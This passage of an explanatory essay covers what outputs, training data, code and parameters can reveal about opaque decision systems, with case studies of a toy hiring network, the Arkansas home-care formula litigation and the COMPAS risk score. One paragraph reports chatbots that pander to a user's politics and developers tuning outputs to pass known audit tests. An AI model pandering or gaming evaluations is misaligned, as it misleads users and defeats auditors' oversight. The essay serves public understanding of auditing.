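# Black-box AI decisions: what a model's outputs and training data can and cannot explain

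## Where a trained model keeps its rules, and what there is to inspect

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not know, either because someone keeps them secret or because they are too complex to follow. Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort job applications, flag hospital patients or score prisoners are black boxes. IBM's *What is black box AI?* gives the example of a résumé screener. Users see the résumés they submit and the assessments they get back, but they do not know which factors the model considered or how it weighed them.

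In some software, the source code (the instructions that programmers wrote) contains the rule for a decision, but in most modern AI it does not. People often say that a model's output does not show how the model arrived at it, and that checking the training data (the examples from which developers built the model) is a weak substitute for reading the source code. The second claim depends on the assumption that the rule is in the source code. A very simple job screener can show the difference between the two kinds of software.

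### One screener, built twice

Suppose a company wants software that rejects some applicants and passes the rest to a recruiter. Its application form boils each person down to 20 yes/no fields, one of which records whether the applicant has an employment gap of more than 12 months. A programmer could write the screener in four lines:

```
if applicant.gap_over_12_months:
    reject(applicant)
else:
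    advance(applicant)
```

Anyone who can read a little code can see how the screener treats every possible applicant. Filters like this are common. The Harvard Gazette's *New study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021) reported that half of US companies filter out people with an employment gap of more than six months. ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates* quotes a Harvard Business School report which found that most automated recruiting systems also use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something else, such as a college degree for skills and work ethic. The employment gap is presumably a proxy too, but the four lines of code don't show what it stands in for.

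The company could instead take its recruiters' past decisions and train a small neural network on them. A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers. Stripped of detail, the code that trains it looks like this:

```
parameters = random_numbers()
for fields, past_decision in old_applications:
    score = network(fields, parameters)
    parameters = adjust(parameters, score, past_decision)
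```

No line of the code mentions an employment gap. If the same code were run on a file of mushrooms marked edible or poisonous, it would produce a mushroom sorter. The two models differ in their parameters (also called weights), the numbers set during training that determine what a model does with an input.

Language models follow the same pattern. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits everything needed to train and run a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of Python. According to a summary on MarketNews, the model has 4,192 parameters, trains in about a minute on a laptop and then generates plausible new names, while ChatGPT differs in scale and engineering. A reader could understand all 200 lines and still not know which names the model will generate.

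### From fields to a decision

To see what the parameters do, shrink the form to three fields: gap, degree, and referral by a current employee, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. A network with two intermediate units, A and B, might work as follows (the numbers are invented):

```
A     =  1.7 × gap − 0.9 × degree − 0.7 × referral − 0.2
B     = −0.8 × gap + 1.1 × degree + 0.5 × referral − 0.1
total =  2.0 × A   − 1.5 × B      − 0.3
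```

If A or B is negative, the network replaces it with zero before computing the total. Without that step, the three lines would reduce to a single weighted sum, and adding units would not help. The network then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 using a standard function, 1 / (1 + e^−total), and the company rejects anyone who scores above 0.5.

For an applicant with a gap and a degree but no referral, A is 1.7 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.6, and B is −0.8 + 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. The total is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65, so the company rejects the applicant. The values of A and B are activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes one input. They change from applicant to applicant, while the eleven parameters stay the same.

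Training sets those eleven numbers, starting from random values. For each old application, the program computes a score and compares it with the label, the value the developers want the model to predict, which here is 1 if the recruiter rejected the person and 0 if not. If the recruiter advanced this applicant, the label is 0 and the score of 0.65 is 0.65 too high. The program then uses calculus to find how fast a standard measure of error would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter. For the weight on A, the rate is the error times the activation, 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. To reduce the error, the program lowers the weight by a fraction of that rate, perhaps a tenth, from 2.0 to about 1.96. It adjusts the other ten parameters in the same way and goes on to the next application. In Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, compared a network to a box with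 millions of knobs, which training adjusts until the box gives the right outputs for the examples.

The rule encoded in the eleven numbers is easy to find by testing every kind of applicant, because three yes/no fields allow only eight. The network rejects everyone with a gap, unless they have both a degree and a referral. No programmer wrote that exception, and few people would spot it by reading the numbers. For the full form, a network with eight intermediate units would have 177 parameters, and there would be more than a million possible kinds of applicant to test.

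### Rules that left the code

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking code more than once, and the releases show it moving from written rules to trained ones. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Models had learned how to rank tweets from records of what users had liked, shared and answered, so the code did not specify it. Twitter withheld both the models and the data for privacy reasons, so outsiders could not use the code to find out why a given tweet had reached a given user. They could find some hand-written rules, such as one that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. But Narayanan warned against reading this as a two- to fourfold gain in reach, because reach also depends on how users respond.

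By January 2026, little of that kind remained. X (2026) says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and that it relies instead on a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) found that the release contained no trained parameters, no training data, and no values for the weights that combine predicted likes, replies and blocks into a score. In May, X added a trained model that outsiders can run, but only a miniature one. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that preferences visible in earlier versions of the code are now inside the trained model.

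Training code is still worth reading because it shows what the developers trained the model to optimize. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" in one of the formulas behind its news feed. The change amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have asked about that choice much earlier.

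Contrary to the common claim about data and code, Narayanan writes that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. If he is right, someone who must choose between a trained model's data and its code should usually take the data. But the data is not sufficient. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the network's design, settings and learning algorithm, and that these models can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Suppose every past applicant with a gap lacked a referral, and every past applicant without a gap had one. A model could then rely on either field and fit the old decisions equally well.

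### What recorded decisions leave open

Outputs have a similar weakness, which can be measured for the full form. Twenty yes/no fields allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, different applicants. Suppose an observer collects decisions on 10,000 different applicants and finds that the screener rejected exactly those with a gap. The four-line rule fits these decisions, but so does every other rule that gives the same answers on those 10,000, whatever it gives on the remaining 1,038,576. Each remaining applicant could be rejected or not, so the number of rules that fit is 2^1,038,576, which is more than 312,000 digits long.

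Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and an observer has good reason to prefer a simple one, but that preference is an assumption that doesn't come from the records. Some of the rival rules are also quite sensible. The three-field network agrees with the four-line rule on seven of the eight kinds of applicant. They differ only on applicants with a gap, a degree and a referral, so if no such person has ever applied, both rules produce the same records.

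A rival rule may also use a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the company froze hiring one December and rejected everyone who applied that month. If one of the 20 fields marks December applications, it predicts rejection in the old records, and training may give it a large weight. Decisions collected between January and November would not reveal that weight.

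More records of the same sort do not help much, but a single well-chosen query can. For example, testing a made-up applicant with a gap, a degree and a referral distinguishes the network from the four-line rule. The most familiar query of this kind is the counterfactual test, which changes one thing in an input to see whether the decision changes. For the applicant who scored 0.65, removing the gap lowers the score to 0.14, and adding a referral lowers it to 0.21. Either change reverses the rejection. Removing the degree raises the score to 0.94, so the applicant is still rejected. These results describe one person; for anyone without a gap, neither the degree nor the referral makes any difference.

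How much a tester can learn from queries depends on what they can assume about the rule. If the rule uses only one of the 20 fields, the tester can find it with 21 queries, one for a starting applicant and 20 for variants that each flip one field. With no assumptions, the tester has to try all 1,048,576 applicants. A computer can do that for this form, but not for résumés written in free text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. A tester can therefore use queries to find failures, but not to show that there are none.

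Cen and Alur consider the freedom to choose inputs one of the main strengths of testing a model from outside, because an auditor can try situations that have not arisen yet. By contrast, the rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, call for historical data and allow invented test cases only when there is too little of it for a statistically significant result.

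### Opaque for what reason, and to whom

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending whose vendor does not publish the formula. The second is lack of expertise, as when an applicant who cannot read code is judged by the four-line screener. The third is complexity, which keeps even experts with full access from understanding a model. Disclosure removes secrecy, and hiring an expert makes up for missing expertise, but neither does much about complexity. IBM calls models that are opaque because of their complexity "organic black boxes" and notes that they remain so even when their code is shared.

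Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters came out of its training data. To find the causes, Søgaard starts with models that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of if-then questions), and adds one suspect property at a time. He finds that size can make a model opaque, since a flowchart with a million nested questions is as hopeless to follow as a large network. Smooth numerical values, non-linear steps (such as replacing negative values with zero) and intermediate units without an everyday meaning do not have this effect. He has found no small model that is inference-opaque, but grants that he cannot prove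 size is the only cause.

Training-opacity comes instead from training on small batches of examples when the result depends on their order. Even a network with two parameters has this problem, since thousands of examples may have adjusted each parameter up and down. For example, you can work out the three-field screener's rule by trying eight applicants, but you can't tell from the finished network which old applications produced the exception for people with a degree and a referral.

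If size is what makes a model hard to understand, hand-written software can have the same problem, because readers can get lost in a long enough set of rules. A dispute over home-care hours in Arkansas depended on rules of this kind. Søgaard also objects to the idea that a network's workings are hidden, since every multiplication is explicit and an engineer could in theory print them all out. People's reasoning can't be inspected this way. He imagines a doctor whose past patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who may now be using eyebrows to diagnose the condition without knowing it. The reasoning of the recruiters whose decisions trained the screener is no easier to inspect.

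### What an inspector can ask for

An applicant who asks "Why did the screener reject me?" may want to know which inputs mattered, how the screener turned them into a decision, or whether the reason was acceptable. Counterfactual tests can partly identify the inputs that mattered. The steps are in the model's parameters and activations. Whether it is acceptable to reject someone over a gap depends on the job and the law, and can't be determined from the network's numbers. Much of US law also considers intent, as Cen and Alur note, and the developers' intent can't be read from a trained model.

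| Object of inspection | What it offers for the trained screener | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Decisions on particular applicants, real or invented | The steps, and the treatment of applicants nobody has tried |
| Training data | Old applications and decisions, with any bias or shortcut in them | Which of the patterns the model uses |
| Source code | The design of the network, the label and the training procedure | The rule |
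| Parameters | The whole rule, as numbers | What the numbers amount to in words, if there are many |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers for one applicant | What each number stands for |

Black-box access lets someone only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets them examine and alter its parameters and activations. Casper and colleagues put source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and the results of internal tests. This grouping makes the usual contrast between data and code seem rather odd, because both are evidence of how developers made the model rather than parts of the model itself.

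Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum, because it yields evidence about the system in use, exposes few trade secrets, and lets an auditor run the same test on differently built models. They compare it to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting every component, and they accept that some audits need more access. Casper and colleagues think outside tests are too easy to cheat, because a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. To show what inside access adds, they use the example of chatbots that pander to a user's politics. Testers can compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users, but finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal numbers would be stronger evidence against pandering.

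They also recall that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated. For a trained model, Google was partly right, since the source code does not contain the rule, but it left out the parameters, which do contain it.

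## Arkansas home care: what was found when the rules were read

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care people got through ARChoices, a program that pays aides to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat in their own homes. ARChoices is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before 2016, the nurse who assessed each person decided the number of hours. The formula involved no machine learning. People had written its rules, so anyone who obtained them could, with some effort, work out why a patient got a certain number of hours.

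### How the formula set the hours

Nurses still visited and asked more than 280 questions, according to *ARChoices*, a set of slides from Legal Aid of Arkansas for people facing cuts. Only about 60 of the items affected the hours, Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Some recorded diagnoses, treatments or symptoms such as fever. Others scored how much help a person needed with a task such as eating, generally from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The formula, known as Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), used a flowchart to sort people into 23 groups based on the answers, and everyone in a group got the same hours.

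The real flowchart runs to about 20 printed pages. A miniature version, with invented rules and hours, might look like this:

```
dependent = how many of four daily tasks score 4 or more
if serious_diagnosis:
    if dependent >= 3: hours = 40
    else:              hours = 28
else:
    if dependent >= 3: hours = 24
    else:              hours = 15
```

Someone with a serious diagnosis and scores of 5, 4, 4 and 2 gets 40 hours a week. If the nurse writes 3 instead of one of the 4s, the same person gets 28, a loss of about 50 hours a month. Lecher found similar drops under the real formula, where some people lost dozens of hours a month if they scored a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items.

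InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the grouping. The state chose the hours for each group, and a vendor called the Center for Information Management wrote the software. Arkansas defended the change as more objective than nurses' judgment, which it considered open to favoritism. Beneficiaries said the state had shown no evidence of favoritism.

### Who lost hours

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week, the maximum under the old program. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her she would now get 32. Her condition had not improved, and neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand the cut.

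A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Lecher reported that Arkansas officials said a substantial percentage had gained hours, but according to Legal Aid's slides, the state provided no data on the size of the cuts or increases. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20 to 60% of them. Legal Aid inferred that the most disabled people had fared worst, which is plausible, but people with large losses are also the most likely to look for a lawyer.

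Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid attorney who led the challenge, told Lecher that only nine of 196 people who appealed had won, and that most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. A calculation is hard to contest when nobody at the hearing can explain it, and the official in charge of the program testified that he did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one at the agency who could explain it.

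### The mistake that came out at trial

Legal Aid sued the state in federal court in May 2016. By the trial that October, the only remaining plaintiff was Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) recounts that the state had cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had invented the algorithm, testified. De Liban asked him whether he could sort a person's assessment into a group himself. Fries worked through Jacobs' answers and put her in a different group than the software had. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted the mistake and promised to restore her hours.

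The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not take diabetes into account. A separate error in coding cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours. The Markup (2020) describes both as inadvertent failures by the vendor, but only the cerebral palsy error is undisputed. The vendor's president called it "an error on our part", but said of the diabetes version that his company had thought it was doing things the right way. Fries estimated that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, or roughly 1,500 people in a program of 8,000, but he declined to call it an error. New York used the same version, and he thought the choice between the two versions was very close.

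### What the courts ordered

The courts' orders depended on whether the state had told people enough, not on whether the formula was right. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected the claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for setting hours, but ruled that it had not given Jacobs proper notice. The state had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for a cut. The ruling covered only Jacobs, but the state promised to fix its notices for everyone. It then rewrote them and resumed using the algorithm.

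In January 2017, seven beneficiaries sued in state court, in the case that became *Arkansas DHS v. Ledgerwood*, arguing that the state had adopted the formula without properly announcing it. The judge temporarily barred the state from cutting the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. The plaintiffs put their average loss of hours at 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. They described harms that included going without food and remaining in soiled clothing, according to the legal research service Midpage (2017).

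In May 2018, the judge barred the state from using the formula for any of the program's roughly 8,000 beneficiaries until it adopted the rule properly. The state issued an emergency rule instead, and the judge held it in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because the emergency rule had not violated the order's express terms (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The state had meanwhile adopted a new rule with proper notice, and the judge lifted the ban.

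### What the records alone could have shown

Anyone with each person's hours from before and after the change could calculate that 47% of beneficiaries had lost hours, without reading the rules. A statistician who also had the assessment answers might have noticed that people with diabetes got no more hours than otherwise similar people without it.

The records could not have shown whether leaving out diabetes was a mistake. New York used the same version, which suggests that a state could reasonably choose to leave it out. Someone could call the omission an error only if they knew which version Arkansas was supposed to be using.

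The miniature flowchart shows why a coding fault can be hard to spot. Suppose the software fails to recognize cerebral palsy as a serious diagnosis. Someone who has it and needs help with three tasks then gets 24 hours instead of 40. That figure doesn't look wrong, because it is correct for someone with the same scores and no serious diagnosis. A counterfactual test would expose the fault's effect, because the hours would stay at 24 with or without the diagnosis. But beneficiaries had no way to run such a test, and the result would not have told them what the state intended.

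In Jacobs's case, Fries needed only the written rules, her answers and the software's result, not the vendor's code. The written rules were the software's specification, which is the programmers' term for a description of what software should do. Without a specification, Fries could have suspected the result was wrong but could not have shown it.

Other complaints were about the formula's inputs. De Liban described an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. He also said that different assessments of the same people, in the same condition, had produced wildly different scores, though Fries said studies suggest this rarely happens. Such errors can occur even if the software is correct. To find them, someone has to compare the assessment with the patient or with a second assessment.

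De Liban and Fries also disagreed about whether catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours. A flowchart can have that effect if an early step puts everyone with pneumonia in a group that gets fewer hours. Reading the rules could settle this disagreement, but it could not explain why a group got 35 hours rather than 46. The state set those figures and, according to Legal Aid's slides, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

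### Why reading the code may not be enough

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Code is hard to read, even for experts. They cite Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used internet security software. Although it was a common programming error in code that anyone could inspect, it went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. Programs can also behave differently depending on the time of day or on other software they rely on. For a trained model, the code reveals only the learning method.

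Even if a state publishes a rule, people may wonder whether it used that rule in their case. In Arkansas, a patient who had read the standard version of the algorithm, which counts diabetes, would have learned the wrong rule, because the vendor was running a different one.

Kroll and colleagues think disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography offers an alternative. An agency could publish a commitment, which fixes a rule in advance without revealing it. With each decision, it could then issue a zero-knowledge proof that the rule produced the decision, still without revealing the rule. This would suit tax audits, where publishing the rule would help cheats. It would have helped Jacobs less. If the state had committed to the version that left out diabetes, every proof would have been valid and she would still have had 35 hours. Kroll and colleagues accept that following a rule consistently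 does not make it a good rule. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to their paper, adds that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools cannot guarantee that a decision is unbiased.

There is also a mathematical limit, known as Rice's theorem. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how someone wrote it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then no automatic checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can read any program and determine whether it would ever set a person's hours to zero. Give it this one:

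```
run(mystery_program)    # ignore its results
hours = 0
```

The second line takes effect only if the mystery program finishes, so a checker that could check these two lines could also determine whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Auditors can still prove things about particular programs, because the theorem only rules out a checker that works on all of them. The miniature flowchart always finishes, and it takes only a score for each of four tasks and whether the person has a serious diagnosis. With seven possible scores per task, that makes 4,802 possible inputs, so a tester could try them all. Kroll and colleagues point out that reading code and testing it work well together, because if the code treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test can stand for the class. Someone who has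 read the miniature and trusts the line that counts tasks can therefore check it with four tests, one for each branch.

### A line to contest

A patient who knows the rules can challenge a specific part of the decision. Dobbs could argue that a nurse scored one task too low or that the software mishandled her diagnosis, rather than just that 32 hours is too few. After the federal ruling, the state began giving people lists of the items that had changed since their last assessment, which makes it much easier to dispute a nurse's scoring.

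The rules also show who is responsible for a problem. A bad cutoff in the flowchart is interRAI's responsibility, a coding error is the vendor's, and the hours for each group are the state's decision about how much care to pay for. Correcting a faulty line can help everyone it affects. But when a patient wins an individual appeal, Tech Policy Press notes, the algorithm stays the same, and the next person has to appeal over the same problem.

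Written rules can also be compared across states. For *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil obtained details of the rules that five jurisdictions use to decide who qualifies for home care at all. They found that a person who qualifies in New Jersey might not qualify in Washington, DC, and they take this as evidence that the rules reflect policy and budget goals rather than an objective measure of need.

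This took a lot of legal work. The federal court awarded fees for 378.9 hours on Jacobs' case alone, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). The state's next system had simpler rules, but it did not provide more generous care. It classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the first system.

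## COMPAS: judging a secret prison score from its results

At the Arkansas trial, a lawyer could show a patient's answers to the man who designed the rules and ask him to work out the result. Defendants have not been able to do that with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS to courts, jails and prison systems across the US but keeps the exact calculation secret, so journalists and academics have tried to infer it from thousands of scores that a Florida county released.

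### From a questionnaire to a number

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It starts with a questionnaire of up to 137 items, which staff fill in from a person's criminal file and an interview. The items include past arrests, how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage, and whether their mother was ever arrested. Race is not one of the questions, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that made COMPAS famous. The software turns the answers into separate scores from 1 to 10 for risks such as general and violent reoffending. It also assesses "needs" such as housing and drug treatment.

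The company's guide for practitioners gives the form of the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce. With the weights numbered for clarity, it looks like this:

```
violence score = − w1 × age
                 − w2 × age at first arrest
                 + w3 × history of violence
                 + w4 × vocation and education
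                 + w5 × history of noncompliance
```

The last three quantities are subscales that each combine several questionnaire items, up to 26 in all. The company does not publish the weights or how it builds the subscales. A final step converts the result to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in the local population.

The company has described COMPAS as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that puts a weighted sum through the same function that the three-field job screener used for its final score. Unlike a deep network, it has no intermediate units, so anyone with the weights and the subscales could do the calculation by hand. COMPAS is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, and only to some people. The company says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. But as Rudin, Wang and Coker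 point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that access does not extend to the person being scored.

Wisconsin's prison department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012. Broward County, Florida, has used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and New York's parole board consults it. It is still in use. A 2026 study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, examines its accuracy at a New Mexico jail.

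### What Eric Loomis asked for

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, and gave him six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

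Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation, because the score described groups rather than him, and because it took gender into account. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

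In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, though not the formula, and that including gender made the score more accurate. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

The ruling does restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must also carry five written warnings, which the Harvard Law Review lists in *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017):

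- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it calculates the scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they cannot identify particular high-risk individuals.
- COMPAS relies on a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its makers designed it to help the prison department with decisions after sentencing.

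The court cited ProPublica's investigation, published less than two months earlier (ProPublica, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, 2016).

These warnings give a judge reasons to distrust the score but no way to correct it. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, observes that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defense does. In Loomis's case, the judge treated the score as corroborating other evidence, including Loomis's record on supervision. But the published formula for the violence score includes a "history of noncompliance", which covers items such as being on probation at the time of the offense. The score may partly have repeated what the judge already knew, and nobody without the weights could tell how much.

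### A wrong answer of unknown weight

New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez release in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rebecca Wexler told his story in a 2017 New York Times article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs to his assessment, but without knowing how the inputs were weighted, he could not explain what difference the error made or persuade anyone to correct it. He returned to the board the next year with the same score, had to argue for parole in spite of it, and was granted parole.

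The error was harmless if the disputed item had little or no weight, but it may have kept Rodríguez in prison for months longer if the item had a lot. He could have found out without the formula if someone at the agency had changed that one answer, run the software again and compared the two scores. This is the simplest kind of counterfactual test, and it would have revealed nothing about the weights except how that item affected his score.

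Errors of this kind are probably common. If staff got only 1% of items wrong, about three quarters of 137-item forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin and colleagues are too pessimistic in suggesting that, at this rate, almost every questionnaire of 100 or more items could contain several. At least one of the 26 items that can affect the violence score would be wrong on about 23% of forms, so many people could have a grievance without being able to tell whether the error matters.

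Even a corrected score might not have explained the board's decision. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, found that New York's commissioners sometimes denied parole despite low COMPAS scores, and that in 90% of the interviews they sampled, the original crime was at least part of the reason for denial. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, describes boards across the country that may deny parole for unclear reasons. With a readable formula, Rodríguez could have seen how his score was calculated, but he still wouldn't have known how the commissioners reasoned.

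### The error rates in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the nonprofit newsroom used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica treated a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For the 7,214 people with enough follow-up data, the predictions were right 65% of the time. The mistakes fell differently on Black and white defendants:

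| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in the data. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people without a new arrest, so it kept over 40% more rearrested people than it should have. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45% to 36% and also lowers the percentages in the last row. It has little effect on the first two rows, on which ProPublica based its charge of bias.

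The company rejected that charge, citing the last row. Medium and high scores were about equally reliable for both groups, which was how the company defined fairness. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another will have a new arrest. A score flags 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second, and in each group 60% of those flagged will have a new arrest. The score wrongly flags 20 people in the first group, or 40% of the 50 who will have no new arrest, and 12 in the second, or 17% of 70. It is equally reliable in both groups when it flags someone, but false alarms are more than twice as common in the first. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new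 arrest, so a gap in false alarms was to be expected.

Analyzing the scores can't settle which row a court should care about. Arrests are also an imperfect proxy for crimes. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor interviewed by ProPublica for a later article, notes that Black and white people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but that police arrest Black people more because they patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily. If so, policing accounts for part of the difference in arrest rates.

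ProPublica also tested whether race made a difference between otherwise similar defendants. It ran a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, estimating the chance of a medium or high score from race, sex, age, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than similar white defendants to get a medium or high score.

The 45% figure depends on which defendants one compares. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later arrest, the regression predicts an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical Black man, it predicts a 26% chance, which is 45% higher. If both men had five prior offenses, the chances would be 45% and 57%, and the Black man's would be only 26% higher. But the regression finds a gap in every such comparison, and this gap seemed to suggest that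 the formula used race or something closely tied to it.

### As accurate with two inputs

Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than the guesses of people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Their simple linear formula, which used only age and number of previous convictions, was 67% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). The formula rates young people with many convictions as high-risk, which Farid called "kind of obvious".

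equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the risk assessment had six inputs, not 137, because most of the questionnaire measures needs. It also suspected that the two-input formula had been overfitted, meaning that it matched quirks of the data that would not recur elsewhere. The correction about the inputs seems fair, if six means subscales and ages rather than single questions. The worry about overfitting is weaker. A formula with two weights and a constant has little room to memorize thousands of cases, although data from one county can't show how well it would do in another.

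COMPAS may use more than age and criminal record even if a rule based only on those two is about as accurate. Two rules that are right for 65% and 67% of people could disagree about as many as 68% of them, if they never made a mistake about the same person. Similar accuracy is therefore little evidence that two formulas work alike, but it does weaken the case for buying a secret one. Rudin has long argued for using models that people can read instead.

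### A curve at the bottom of the scores

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula. They could not fit an equation to all its inputs, because the public records contained criminal histories but none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

They got around this by looking at the lowest scores. According to the company's guide, only age and age at first arrest can reduce a score, and everything else can only add to it. At any age, the people with the lowest scores should be those first arrested at that age, with no other criminal history and the most favorable answers to the remaining questions. Since nothing else has raised these scores, the differences between the lowest scores at different ages must come from age. If the published equation were correct, plotting the lowest scores against age would produce a straight line.

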